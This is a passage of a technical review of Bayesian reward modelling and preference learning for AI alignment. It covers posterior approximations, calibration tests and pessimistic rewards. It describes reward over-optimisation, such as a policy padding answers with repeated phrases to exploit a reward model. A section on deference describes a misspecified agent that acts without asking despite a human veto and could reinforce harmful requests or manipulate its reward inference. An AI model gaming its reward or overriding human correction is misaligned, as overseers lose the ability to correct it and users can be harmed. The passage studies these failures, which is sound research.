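Some mistakes follow a pattern that the analyst can model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer preferences from sequences of actions rather than answers to pairwise questions, but use the same form of inference. Each hypothesis combines a reward function with a set of beliefs, a level of random noise and a tendency to give in to temptation, and Bayes' rule updates all four together.

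Hyperbolic discounting models temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which is valued at only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days, because their discounted values are $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this reversal, while a "sophisticated" one plans around it.

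In one example, someone walks through a small town three times, and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model in which random noise is the only source of error implies that they prefer doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because on some routes the person passes the doughnut shop and may have given in to temptation. This probability rises if the prior makes random noise less likely.

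False beliefs can similarly change the conclusion. Someone who takes a long route to the café past a closed noodle shop may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may have wanted noodles and not known the noodle shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain similar routes, and the participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This shows that the model reasons about others roughly as people do, but the walkers were fictional, so it doesn't show that the inferred preferences are correct. A system that always blames temptation could also overrule what a person wants, since someone who keeps buying doughnuts may simply like them.

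### Why richer models can lose identifiability

Every extra explanation for a choice gives the model another way to fit the same data. Suppose a rater chooses A over B 60% of the time. BBQ's formula can reproduce this with a quality of 1 and a reward difference of 0.41, a quality of 0.5 and a difference of 0.85, or a quality just above 0.2 and an extremely large difference. More comparisons of this pair would not show which explanation is correct.

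Comparisons of other pairs can help estimate a rater's quality. Suppose a rater chooses A over B 73.1% of the time, and B over C just as often. They should then choose A over C 88% of the time if their quality is 1, and 85% of the time if it is 0.8. Separating these predictions by two standard errors takes about 350 comparisons of A with C, even if the analyst knows the other two probabilities exactly. The unscreened raters in the image study averaged 33 comparisons each. BBQ can estimate their quality only because it assumes that everyone shares the same rewards, and this assumption also causes it to treat a minority's taste as carelessness.

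Beliefs are harder to separate from preferences using choices alone. If 80% of people choose a chatbot answer that contains a false claim, they may like its style or believe the claim. The analyst could show a correction to a random half of participants before they choose. If the share falls to 40% among those who see it, the belief had raised the answer's inferred reward by about 1.8 units, and the choices made after the correction give a better estimate of what people want. This experiment requires the analyst to know that the claim is false, which ordinary comparisons would not reveal, however many were collected.

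## Do the guarantees survive in neural reward models and in policies optimised against them?

The convergence proof for a weighted-sum reward relied on a fixed set of weights and a loss with a single lowest point. It doesn't cover a neural reward model, which has millions or billions of weights and a loss with many low points. Developers also use the reward model to search for high-scoring answers. This tends to find answers whose scores are too high, so an error that would be harmless on randomly chosen answers can do serious damage.

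### Approximate posteriors for neural networks

Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample the exact posterior of a small model, but it is too slow for a large network. In its standard form, each step scores all the training comparisons again, and the chain has to move between many separate regions of weight space that fit the data about equally well. Even a Gaussian approximation with a full covariance matrix is impractical to store. For a network with 70 million weights, which is small by current standards, the matrix would have 4.9 × 10¹⁵ entries and fill about 20 petabytes.

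The most common substitute is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained from different random starting points. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, describes the usual calculation, in which the mean of the members' scores is the estimated reward and their standard deviation is its uncertainty. Some ensembles also train each member on a different resample of the data. Ensembles that use less compute train only small separate networks on top of one shared language model.

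The spread of an ensemble's scores measures how much a score depends on the random start and the resample. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with the same underlying language model and training data gave different scores to identical answers. But an ensemble's members can also share an error, for instance from biased labels, and the spread doesn't reveal it. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The members' scores then have a spread of about 0.45, while the mean of a large ensemble has a typical error of 0.89. A 95% interval based on the spread would contain the true reward only 67% of the time.

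*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that when Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's spread as a measure of uncertainty to decide which comparisons to collect, they did no better than by choosing at random. Doob's theorem does not support this measure either, because it concerns a posterior obtained from Bayes' rule, whereas an ensemble gives every member equal weight, whatever its prior probability and likelihood.

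The Laplace approximation treats one trained model as the posterior mode and measures how sharply the log posterior curves there. It then replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the mode, with the inverse of that curvature as its covariance. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) kept the computation manageable by using low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000 trainable parameters instead of 17 million.

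Yang and colleagues convert uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the score by treating the score as linear in the weights near the mode. The variance of an answer's score is then gᵀΣg, where Σ is the weights' covariance and g lists how much the score changes with each weight. If an unusual answer depends on weights that the training comparisons hardly constrained, its score's variance stays close to the large value implied by the prior.

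The Gaussian covers only the region around one mode and treats the frozen weights as certain. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) restricts it further to the last layer of a trained model and uses the result to choose which questions to ask. If the earlier layers give a correct answer and a subtly wrong one the same internal representation, the last layer must give them equal scores, and the calculated uncertainty about the difference between their scores is zero.

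The Bernstein–von Mises theorem would justify approximating the posterior as Gaussian if the model had a fixed number of parameters, a unique true value for them and plenty of data. An adapter may have more trainable parameters than there are comparisons. Its parameters also have no unique true value, since doubling the matrix B and halving the matrix A leaves their product unchanged.

A variational posterior approximates the exact posterior with the distribution from some simpler family that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(approximation ‖ exact posterior). The analyst can minimise this divergence without knowing p(D), which only adds a constant. The approximation's usual fault is that it is too narrow. In the earlier example where the clearer story was nearly always the funnier one, a high weight on clarity would explain the choices about as well as a high weight on humour.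 Suppose the exact posterior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1 and the pair a correlation of −0.9. A variational posterior that treats the weights as independent gives each one a standard deviation of 0.44. It gives the difference between them a standard deviation of 0.62 instead of 1.95, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty about how the user would trade clarity for humour.

Schwartz's theorem limits how much probability the exact posterior can leave far from the truth. It doesn't apply to the closest approximation to that posterior within a restricted family, and this approximation may put its probability elsewhere.

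### A network that outputs a Beta distribution

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a network to produce an approximate posterior directly. Its input contains a prompt, two answers and N example comparisons that illustrate what the user wants. For each answer, the network computes a utility u and an evidence score s. The chance z that the user prefers answer 1 then has a Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) distribution, where

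μ = σ(u₁ − u₂) and τ = 1 + log(1 + exp(s₁)) + log(1 + exp(s₂)).

The mean μ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, and a larger τ makes the distribution narrower. For a training pair in which the person chose answer 1, the loss is

−E[log z] + (λ/N) × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ), Beta(1, 1)).

The first term favours distributions that predict the choice, and the second pulls them towards the uniform prior. The designer sets λ.

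The network adapts quickly to the examples. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of choices between safer and more harmful answers, its accuracy rose from 68.9% with one example to 89.4% with 32. When the researchers reversed all the labels, so that the examples favoured harmful answers, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 88.4%. An ordinary reward model, which takes no examples and so cannot adapt, scored 87.2% on the original labels and 12.8% on the reversed ones. On RM-Bench, a broader test, the network reached 69.1% with 32 examples, slightly below the ordinary model's 70.2%. Hong and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to make a reward model prefer harmful behaviour.

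These figures test only the mean, μ. It is less clear that τ measures evidence. Suppose the network is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss on pairs of a certain kind, and users choose answer 1 in a share p of them. The best output is then

Beta(1 + pN/λ, 1 + (1 − p)N/λ),

so τ equals 2 + N/λ whatever the users chose. Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in their benchmark tests. With that setting, the loss favours a τ of 12 for every pair with one example and 162 for every pair with 16, even if the examples have nothing to do with the pair. They report that τ grows with the number of examples, but the loss would produce this growth anyway.

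When λ/N is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for a single choice. With λ = 0.1 and 16 examples, it counts one choice 160 times, whereas a tempered posterior corrects overconfidence by giving each choice less weight than Bayes' rule does.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the loss is lowest at a finite τ and at a μ strictly between 0 and 1, and they present this as a guarantee against over-optimisation. This matches the formula above, where the best μ with 16 examples is 0.994 instead of 1 if users always choose answer 1. Any proper prior has the same effect when the choices are unanimous, as with the five out of five discussed earlier. But a finite score can still be wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover answers unlike those in the training data.

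For reinforcement learning, the method scores each answer individually as u × log(1 + exp(s)). This score doesn't reliably penalise weak evidence, because weaker evidence raises the score when u is negative. If u is −1, for example, reducing the second factor from 2 to 0.5 raises the score from −2 to −0.5. Adding the same constant to every u can also change the ranking of answers, even though the predicted choices stay the same.

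A small language model trained with this score solved 45.4% of the 500 problems in MATH500, a mathematics test. It solved 44.6% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 45.0% when trained with a program that checked the final answers. The best and worst results are only four problems apart.

### Neural estimates and the order of answers

Most developers use a single score for each answer rather than a posterior. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) examines what the Bradley–Terry model can guarantee in that case. Each model on Chatbot Arena had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, but a typical answer in a training set appears in only one. A reward model therefore has to predict the answer's score from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes for each prompt and answer.

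Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted choice probabilities converge on the true ones under certain conditions. People must follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward that depends smoothly on the embedding, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. The theorem measures error by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a cap that stops a few extreme mistakes from making it infinite. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on this error shrinks in proportion to

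n^(−k/(k + d)),

where n is the number of comparisons and k is larger for smoother functions. With k = 4 and d = 4, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. With d = 2,048, the embedding size in the experiment with ten reward models, it takes about 10¹⁵⁴ times as many. Real reward models learn much faster than that, probably because preferences depend on far fewer than 2,048 combinations of these numbers, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

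A corollary uses the error in probabilities to bound the error in reward differences. The bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), the inverse of the information in one comparison, so it is loosest when one answer nearly always wins. The corollary holds only in "a large subset of the embedding space", so scores for answers outside that subset could be badly wrong.

Sun and colleagues argue that developers often don't need accurate differences between rewards. If a program generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, any reward model that ranks the answers correctly gives the same result as the true reward. They replaced the Bradley–Terry model with a classifier that predicts whether an answer wins from that answer alone. In tests of choosing the best of 500 answers, with another reward model standing in for human annotators, the classifier generally found better answers,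 but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

When a system weighs the reward against something else, the reward model must get the size of reward differences right as well as their order. In reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at first and β is 1, a true reward difference of 1 gives the better answer 73% of their combined probability. A reward model that orders them correctly but estimates the difference as 3 gives it 95%.

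The correct order is also hard to guarantee from noisy labels. Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of pairs that a model orders correctly, given how often it agrees with the labels. For this bound to exceed the 50% that a coin flip would achieve, the model must disagree with fewer than 1 in 64 labels. Their simulated annotators mislabelled between 5% and 38% of pairs, so even a perfect reward model would have disagreed too often. In the experiments, reward models could still pick good answers under such noise, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

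### Why optimisation finds the errors

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a search for high scores finds both kinds. The simplest search is best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose the true quality of 99.9% of answers follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores these answers perfectly. The remaining 0.1% are nonsense with a true quality of −5, but the reward model gives them a score of 5.

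| Answers generated | Chance of returning nonsense | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −2.0 |

The reward model is right about 99.9% of random answers, so it would do extremely well on an ordinary test. As the search gets longer, the answers first improve and then get much worse, while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning can cause it too, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

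In an example from Yang and colleagues, a language model trained for a long time against a small reward model filled an answer with phrases such as "quality and quality". The small model gave this answer 7.1, while a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, gave it −0.9. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that the same pattern appears in direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

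### Pessimism and its coverage condition

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a policy can fail however many comparisons the analyst collects, even when the model is correct. They assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The maximum-likelihood weights converge on the true ones in the directions that the comparisons cover. Yet they construct a problem with four options in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 units on average, for every sample size above one. With high probability, the loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

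A simpler example with three options shows how this can happen. A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. The analyst compares C with B once, and all other comparisons are between A and B. Half the time, C wins its only comparison, and maximum likelihood gives it the largest reward the analyst allows. The policy then chooses C and loses one unit of reward. The average loss is about 0.5, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it.

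A pessimistic policy ranks options by the lowest reward that is reasonably compatible with the data. After one comparison, that value is far lower for C than for A, so the policy chooses A. In the general version, the algorithm draws a confidence region around the maximum-likelihood weights, finds each policy's lowest expected reward within the region, and selects the policy for which this value is highest. If we leave out some smaller terms, the loss is at most

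constant × √(d/n) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖.

Here φ* is the average feature list of the options the best policy chooses, v is a reference option's feature list, and Σ is the average of ccᵀ from the consistency proof, with features in place of criteria. The last factor measures coverage. It is small when the comparisons vary in the directions that matter for the best policy.

With B as the reference option in the example, this factor is about 1 for A and √n for C. If A is best, the bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but if C were best, the √n would cancel the 1/√n and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The data therefore have to cover what the best policy does, but needn't cover the bad options. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

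They acknowledge that the algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They see the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model as a practical alternative, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. How well this works depends on the penalty's strength, β. In the nonsense example, the best policy would produce nonsense 8% of the time with β = 1 and 75% of the time with β = 0.5.

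### Experiments with pessimistic rewards

For neural networks, researchers replace the confidence region with an approximate posterior and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from each score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such adjustments from a general principle. One version takes the reward distribution that minimises expected reward plus a term proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the adjusted reward is m − kv/2, where k sets the degree of caution. The principle explains the form of the adjustment, but the designer still has to choose k.

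Yang and colleagues summarise early work on ensembles of reward models. Coste and colleagues found that scoring answers by the mean, the worst case or an uncertainty-weighted combination of the members' scores reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped but that a search could still exploit all the members at once.

Suppose a designer scores each answer with five reward models and uses the lowest score, and each model has a 50% chance of overrating a particular nonsensical answer. All five overrate it about 3% of the time if their errors are independent, but 50% of the time if they share the error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* stresses that different random seeds, or even different models, don't guarantee different errors on the answers a search reaches.

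Yang and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation on a reward model with 70 million parameters, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label the training data and score the results. They generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts for best-of-n sampling. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n increased. The Laplace penalty gave considerably better results at large n, and an ensemble also clearly outperformed a single model.

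Yang and colleagues also describe a way to combine the two methods, but it treats the members' errors as independent. With five members and the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, the variance of the mean would be 4.2 times the value their formula gives.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the worst-case approach to training without a separate reward model. Each language model in an ensemble implies a reward for an answer, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under that model and its probability under the original model. The level of these rewards is arbitrary, so the method shifts each member's rewards by an average over data outside that member's own subset before taking the lowest. Otherwise, the minimum might come from whichever member's rewards had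 the lowest level.

The choice of uncertainty method may matter less than these studies suggest. *RewardUQ* finds that model size and initialisation have the largest effect on accuracy and calibration. Most earlier researchers started from a general-purpose language model, but the *RewardUQ* results suggest they would have done better with one already tuned to score answers.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, apply pessimism in reinforcement learning. Their concern is that people compare some behaviours much less often than others. The method has three steps:

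1. A network gives each recorded attempt at a task a Beta(α, β) prior on its chance of beating an average attempt. The parameters act as counts of wins and losses, so the prior is narrower for attempts with more comparisons.
2. An iterative formula combines this prior with the comparisons to find the posterior mode of each attempt's reward. A second network learns to predict a mean and variance for the reward at each moment of the attempt.
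3. The policy maximises its average reward over the worst outcomes instead of over all outcomes.

For an attempt that faced only average opponents, the formula in step 2 gives a reward of log((α + wins)/(β + losses)). The prior comes from the same comparisons as the wins and losses, so the method uses the evidence twice. For an attempt with three wins and one loss, the mode under a uniform prior is log(4/2) = 0.69. If the network has already turned those four results into a Beta(4, 2) prior, the method gives log(7/3) = 0.85. Xu and colleagues prove that the formula reaches the posterior mode whenever one exists, but the proof doesn't ensure that the mode is close to the true reward.

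The experiments used simulated maze and robot tasks, each with a risky region where random noise disturbed the agent's movement. The table compares the method with ordinary preference learning by maximum likelihood.

| Task | Average reward, ordinary / Xu and colleagues | Average of worst 10% of episodes | Average steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 30.8 / 32.6 | −60.0 / −16.6 | 273 / 86 |
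| Maze 2 | 63.2 / 65.4 | 42.3 / 53.1 | 121 / 5 |
| Maze 3 | 64.2 / 70.3 | 22.7 / 48.9 | 71 / 28 |
| Ant robot | −1,815 / −1,896 | −3,092 / −2,215 | 58 / 22 |
| Swimmer robot | −2,822 / −2,913 | −4,513 / −3,498 | 333 / 114 |

The worst episodes improved in all five tasks, though average performance fell slightly in the two robot tasks. The maze results varied a lot between the four random seeds, and the figure of −16.6 has a standard deviation of 59. On the ant task, replacing the learned prior with a uniform one raised the number of risky steps from 22 to 44. Optimising the average instead of the worst outcomes raised it to 53, so both parts of the method seem to matter.

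Xu and colleagues designed the data so that attempts through the risky region were more varied and people compared each of them less often, which made rarity a good sign of danger. If the rarely compared behaviours in a dataset include some unusually good ones, the same caution would steer the policy away from those too. They also fine-tuned two language models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, and report fewer harmful answers on 280 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4o.

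### Deference under a wrong model

Some AI safety researchers hope that uncertainty about rewards will make an agent accept correction from people. Suppose an action is worth 1 to a person who wants it and −1 to a person who doesn't, and the agent assigns probability p to this person wanting it. The person can veto the action but makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting at once has an expected value of 2p − 1, and letting the person decide has an expected value of p − e. Deferring is better when 1 − p is greater than e, which is when the agent is more likely to be wrong than the person is.

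This reason to defer disappears as the posterior narrows, which is a problem if it narrows around the wrong answer. In the example where 60% of people preferred A to B, the misspecified model reached odds of about 160 to 1 that B had the higher reward. An agent with these odds estimates its chance of error at 0.6%, so if it assumes that people make the wrong decision 5% of the time, it will provide B without asking. An objection would lower the odds only to about 8 to 1, so the agent would still go ahead.

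The online essay *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that choosing a prior solves very little, because almost all of the problem is in the assumptions that link behaviour to preferences. An agent that assumes people know their own reward function and act on it with random errors could give someone heroin, see them ask for more, and take the request as evidence that they like it. The essay claims that this policy can be optimal under the agent's assumptions.

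A commenter replied that this depends on the design. If one program infers the reward by a fixed rule and a more capable program acts to make the inferred reward high, the second has an incentive to manipulate the first. In an assistance game, a single agent tries to maximise a fixed reward function that only the person knows. The agent can't expect to shift its own beliefs in a convenient direction, because its current probability equals the average of the posteriors it might reach.

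The reply is correct, but the agent can still end up confident and wrong. Suppose it gives a 10% probability that a person likes heroin. It assumes that after a dose, someone who likes it asks for more 95% of the time, and someone who doesn't asks 5% of the time. It predicts a 14% chance of a request, which would raise its probability to 68%, and an 86% chance of no request, which would lower it to 0.6%. Weighted by their chances, these average to 10%, so the agent expects no change on average. But if the drug makes almost everyone ask for more, the probability will usually rise to 68% after the first request and 98% after the second.

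The commenter accepted that an agent with a wrong model could learn incorrectly in this way and act on what it had learned without intending to manipulate anyone. The result for the person may be much the same as if it had. Another commenter pointed out that an agent's actions can harm people so much that their later behaviour no longer reflects their values. Observing more of that behaviour would not correct the posterior, so designers would need to restrict what the agent can do before it has learned the reward.

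## How are the guarantees tested in practice, and what do the tests show?

A posterior can be narrow and still wrong, so its width doesn't show whether it is accurate. Analysts therefore test their methods mainly by simulating people with known rewards or by comparing a model's predictions with the choices of real people.

### Checking the computation

The posterior that a program reports may differ from the one that Bayes' rule defines, because of a programming error or a poor approximation. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced a general test for this. Applied to preferences, it has four steps:

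1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate a person's choices from that reward function with the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Run the program on these choices and take 99 samples from its posterior.
4. Count how many samples fall below the true value of some quantity, such as r(A) − r(B).

The analyst repeats these steps several hundred times. If the program works, the true value and the samples all come from the same posterior, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Counts clustered at both ends mean the posterior is too narrow, counts clustered in the middle mean it is too wide, and counts clustered at only one end mean the estimates are systematically too high or too low.

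*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) emphasises that the test's sensitivity depends on which quantity the analyst checks. For example, the variational posterior from the previous section treated the weights on clarity and humour as independent, although their correlation in the exact posterior was −0.9. Its 90% intervals would contain the true value 53% of the time for each weight, 40% for the difference between the weights and 98% for their sum. An analyst who checked only the sum would think the posterior was slightly too wide.

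A program that ignores the choices and returns samples from the prior passes the test for every reward difference, because the true rewards also come from the prior. An analyst can catch this by checking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood of the simulated choices. Suppose reward differences of −1, 0 and 1 are equally probable and each simulated person makes 100 comparisons. The true difference has the highest likelihood in about 99% of simulations, but a draw from the prior equals the true difference only a third of the time.

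*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that the test requires a lot of computing because every repetition needs a new fit. If a reward model takes a day to train, 500 repetitions take 500 days of computing. It also notes that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, so calibration isn't guaranteed for a particular person. The test also assumes that the prior and the choice model are correct, so a program can pass it and still be wrong about real people, who may choose quite differently from the simulated ones.

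### Good coverage without much learning

Coverage tests start with the same kind of simulated people. In the simulations mentioned in the first section, Shen and colleagues drew 100 users from the prior for each combination of task (radiology summaries, image captions or stories) and number of comparisons. The table shows the results for 90% intervals for the ratio of each weight to the temperature, averaged over the tasks.

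| Source of the interval | Coverage, 10 comparisons | Average width | Coverage, 25 comparisons | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 88.9% | 0.18 | 89.2% | 0.19 |
| Prior alone | 89.8% | 0.17 | 89.9% | 0.17 |
| Posterior mode, resampling | 8.2% | 0.02 | 20.4% | 0.26 |
| Maximum likelihood, resampling | 53.1% | 11.14 | 61.6% | 8.97 |
| Ridge regression, resampling | 72.8% | 0.60 | 80.0% | 0.91 |
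| Ridge regression, Laplace approximation | 99.9% | 3.05 | 99.7% | 2.81 |

Ridge regression here means a logistic fit that pulls the weights towards zero. The resampling methods refit the model to 200 resampled versions of each user's choices. The posterior mode hardly moves between resamples when data are scarce, so its intervals are far too narrow. The maximum-likelihood intervals are about 60 times as wide as the posterior's and still miss nearly half the true values. This is probably because maximum likelihood often sets some weights to zero in every resample and makes others enormous.

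The posterior clearly beats these alternatives but not the prior. The prior's intervals must have about 90% coverage in this test because the simulation draws the true weights from the prior. Similarly, if 60% of users prefer formal answers, a program that predicts a 60% chance of a formal choice for every new user is perfectly calibrated, even though it has learned nothing about any individual user.

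Evidence of learning has to come from narrower intervals or better predictions. The posterior intervals in the table are slightly wider than the prior ones. In a second set of simulations, the intervals for the weights were 92% to 100% as wide as the prior's, even with up to 100 comparisons. Shen and colleagues point out that the posterior's centre can move while its width stays the same, so the choices may still have had an effect.

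### When the prior or the user changes

The second set of simulations covered 16 settings, with 50 simulated users for each combination of setting, task and number of comparisons. In some settings the analyst's prior was wrong, and in others the user was unusual or made extra mistakes. The ranges below cover results from all three tasks with 10, 25 or 100 comparisons.

| Setting | Coverage of 90% intervals for the weights |
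|---|---|
| Correct prior and model | 87.2% to 91.0% |
| Prior twice as concentrated around equal weights | 70.6% to 77.1% |
| Prior half as concentrated | 92.4% to 98.5% |
| 15% of choices reversed at random | 87.2% to 91.0% |
| User with nearly equal weights | 100% |
| User with three weights of 0.3 | 81.1% to 90.8% |
| User with one weight of 0.8 | 93.6% to 96.6% |

Doubling the prior's concentration reduces its standard deviations by up to 29%. If the weights had a bell-shaped distribution, 90% intervals that were 29% too narrow would contain the true value about three quarters of the time. The observed coverage is close to that, so even 100 comparisons did little to correct the prior. The data's weak influence probably also explains why reversing 15% of the choices did no visible harm.

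Coverage here is an average over all the criteria, and Shen and colleagues warn that this can hide misses on the few large weights. That seems to have happened for the user with one weight of 0.8, where coverage was above 90%. If the intervals always missed the large weight but contained all the others, coverage would be 93.8% in the story task, which has 16 criteria, and 96.6% in the radiology task, which has 29. These figures are almost exactly the ends of the reported range.

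The pattern is similar with three large weights, since missing three of 16 weights gives 81.3% coverage. The intervals therefore appear to have failed for the criteria these users cared about most. Reporting coverage for each user's largest weight would be more useful.

The temperature's prior also affects coverage. Halving the prior's spread left coverage of the weights at 88% to 90%, but cut coverage of the weights divided by the temperature to as little as 79%. The analyst therefore has to test coverage for the quantity that the system will use.

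With real data, where the true rewards are unknown, the analyst can refit the model under several priors and compare the conclusions. If a conclusion changes with the prior, the comparisons are not enough to settle it, as with the two unconnected pairs and first place in the ConHa ranking discussed earlier. Agreement between priors is weaker evidence if they all share an assumption, such as that nobody dislikes humour.

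### False alarms between equal options

An analyst can test a method by measuring how often it declares a difference between two equally good options. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* describes such a test for BBQ, the model that estimates each rater's quality. In each of 10,000 trials, simulated raters compared two equal options 50 times each by flipping a coin. The model then produced a 99% interval for each option, and the researchers counted an error if the two intervals didn't overlap.

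The researchers expected errors in 1% of trials. BBQ made errors in slightly under 1%, and the plain Bayesian Bradley–Terry model in about 0.1%. They conclude that BBQ's intervals are well calibrated and the plain model's are too cautious.

But 1% isn't always the right target for this test. Two correct 99% intervals fail to overlap in about 0.03% of trials if the errors in the two estimates are independent and equally large, and in 1% of trials if the errors are always equal and opposite. The plain model's rate of 0.1% lies between these values, so it doesn't show that its intervals were too wide. Counting how often a direct interval for the reward difference excluded zero would have made the result easier to interpret.

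The simulated raters also had no tastes of their own and answered by coin flip, so the simulation can't reveal the errors that arise when each rater's answers are correlated. Suppose the population is evenly split and two answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.3. With 50 answers per rater, a 1% test that treats all answers as independent would report a difference in about half of all trials.

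### Stopping when the posterior is confident

The interval matters more when a program uses it to decide when to stop asking questions. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) tested such a program with simulated people. Each answer states how many times better one option is than another. After every answer, the program ranks the options again and asks about the highest-ranked pair that it hasn't yet compared.

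The program stops when the posterior probability of a serious loss is 10% or less. A serious loss means that the leading option is worth over 5% less than the best one. If the program doesn't meet this condition, it stops at a fixed limit of two further questions per option after the opening set.

In the table, noise is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of each answer. At a noise level of 0.5, a person who values A three times as much as B would typically give a ratio between 1.8 and 4.9.

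| Options | Noise | Runs that stopped because the posterior was confident | Serious losses among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 28% | 9.5% |

All six loss rates are below 10%, although the last has a 95% confidence interval from 6.6% to 13.5%. The rule is cautious partly because it adds up the risk from each rival option, which counts some of it more than once. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek report that the rule was also cautious when the model matched the simulation and the program was given the noise level.

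These results used a prior guess of 0.6 for the noise. With a guess of 0.3, the program asked fewer questions, but at a true noise level of 0.5 the rate of serious losses rose to between 17.1% and 17.7%. The program begins with as many comparisons as options, and fitting the rewards uses all but one of them, leaving one to estimate the noise. The prior counts as two more. If the true noise is 0.5 and the guess is 0.3, the first estimate is therefore typically about √((2 × 0.3² + 0.5²)/3) = 0.38, so the program underestimates how wrong the answers might be and stops too soon. With a guess of 0.6, the first estimate is about 0.57.

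Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested the runs that stopped early. This is the right comparison for users, who want to know how often the program is wrong when it stops because it has reached the required confidence. An average over all runs would also include those that hit the limit before reaching that confidence.

### Inconsistent answers and a wrong model

*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (Grillo and Zappalà, 2026) reports a broader test of accuracy under noise. In each session, a simulated person ranks three to five options and puts blank cards between neighbouring options, using more cards for a larger difference in preference. The program learns a value function from up to ten sessions. The study combined different numbers of options, criteria, sessions and options per session with four noise levels, giving 768 configurations, each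 run 20 times.

The fitted model always differed from the simulation in two ways. People's true value functions were smooth curves, but the program used three straight segments for each criterion. The program also treated the gaps between options' values as independent, although neighbouring gaps shared an error because the simulation added one random error to each option's value.

At the highest noise level, 50% of gaps were meant to have the wrong number of cards. Because a wrong count often leaves the order unchanged, only 21.5% of all the comparisons implied by the rankings were reversed, or 29.7% of those between neighbours. The posterior mode ordered 87% of pairs correctly when answers were perfectly consistent and 82% at this noise level. Its success at giving each option its exact rank fell from 25% to 17%.

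These figures show that moderate noise and a slightly wrong model need not ruin a ranking. Grillo and Zappalà measured accuracy but not how often intervals contained the true values, so the figures don't show whether the posterior was overconfident.

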